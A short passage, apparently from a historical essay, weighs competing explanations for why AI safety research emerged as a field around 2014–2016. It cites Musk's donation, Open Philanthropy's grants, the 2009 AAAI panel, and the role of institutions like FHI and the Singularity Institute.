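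The explanations conflict when their supporters treat one of them as decisive. If one donor's decision was decisive, the field could easily have failed to appear in 2015, but if progress in AI was decisive, someone would have funded it within a few years anyway. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants are evidence for the second view, though it is unclear from the grants alone how much Musk's earlier donation influenced them.

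The explanations based on slow AI progress and weak institutions differ most clearly over 2009. If weak institutions were the main obstacle, a much larger FHI or Singularity Institute should have been able to turn the AAAI panel's recommendations into a research programme. If slow progress was the main obstacle, the panellists would have remained unworried whatever those organisations did, and the reasons they gave for being unworried support this view. The events of 2014 lend more support to the institutional explanation. Google had the money, the researchers and the most striking results in AI, but people outside Google wrote the book, paid for the conference and drafted most of the research agenda.
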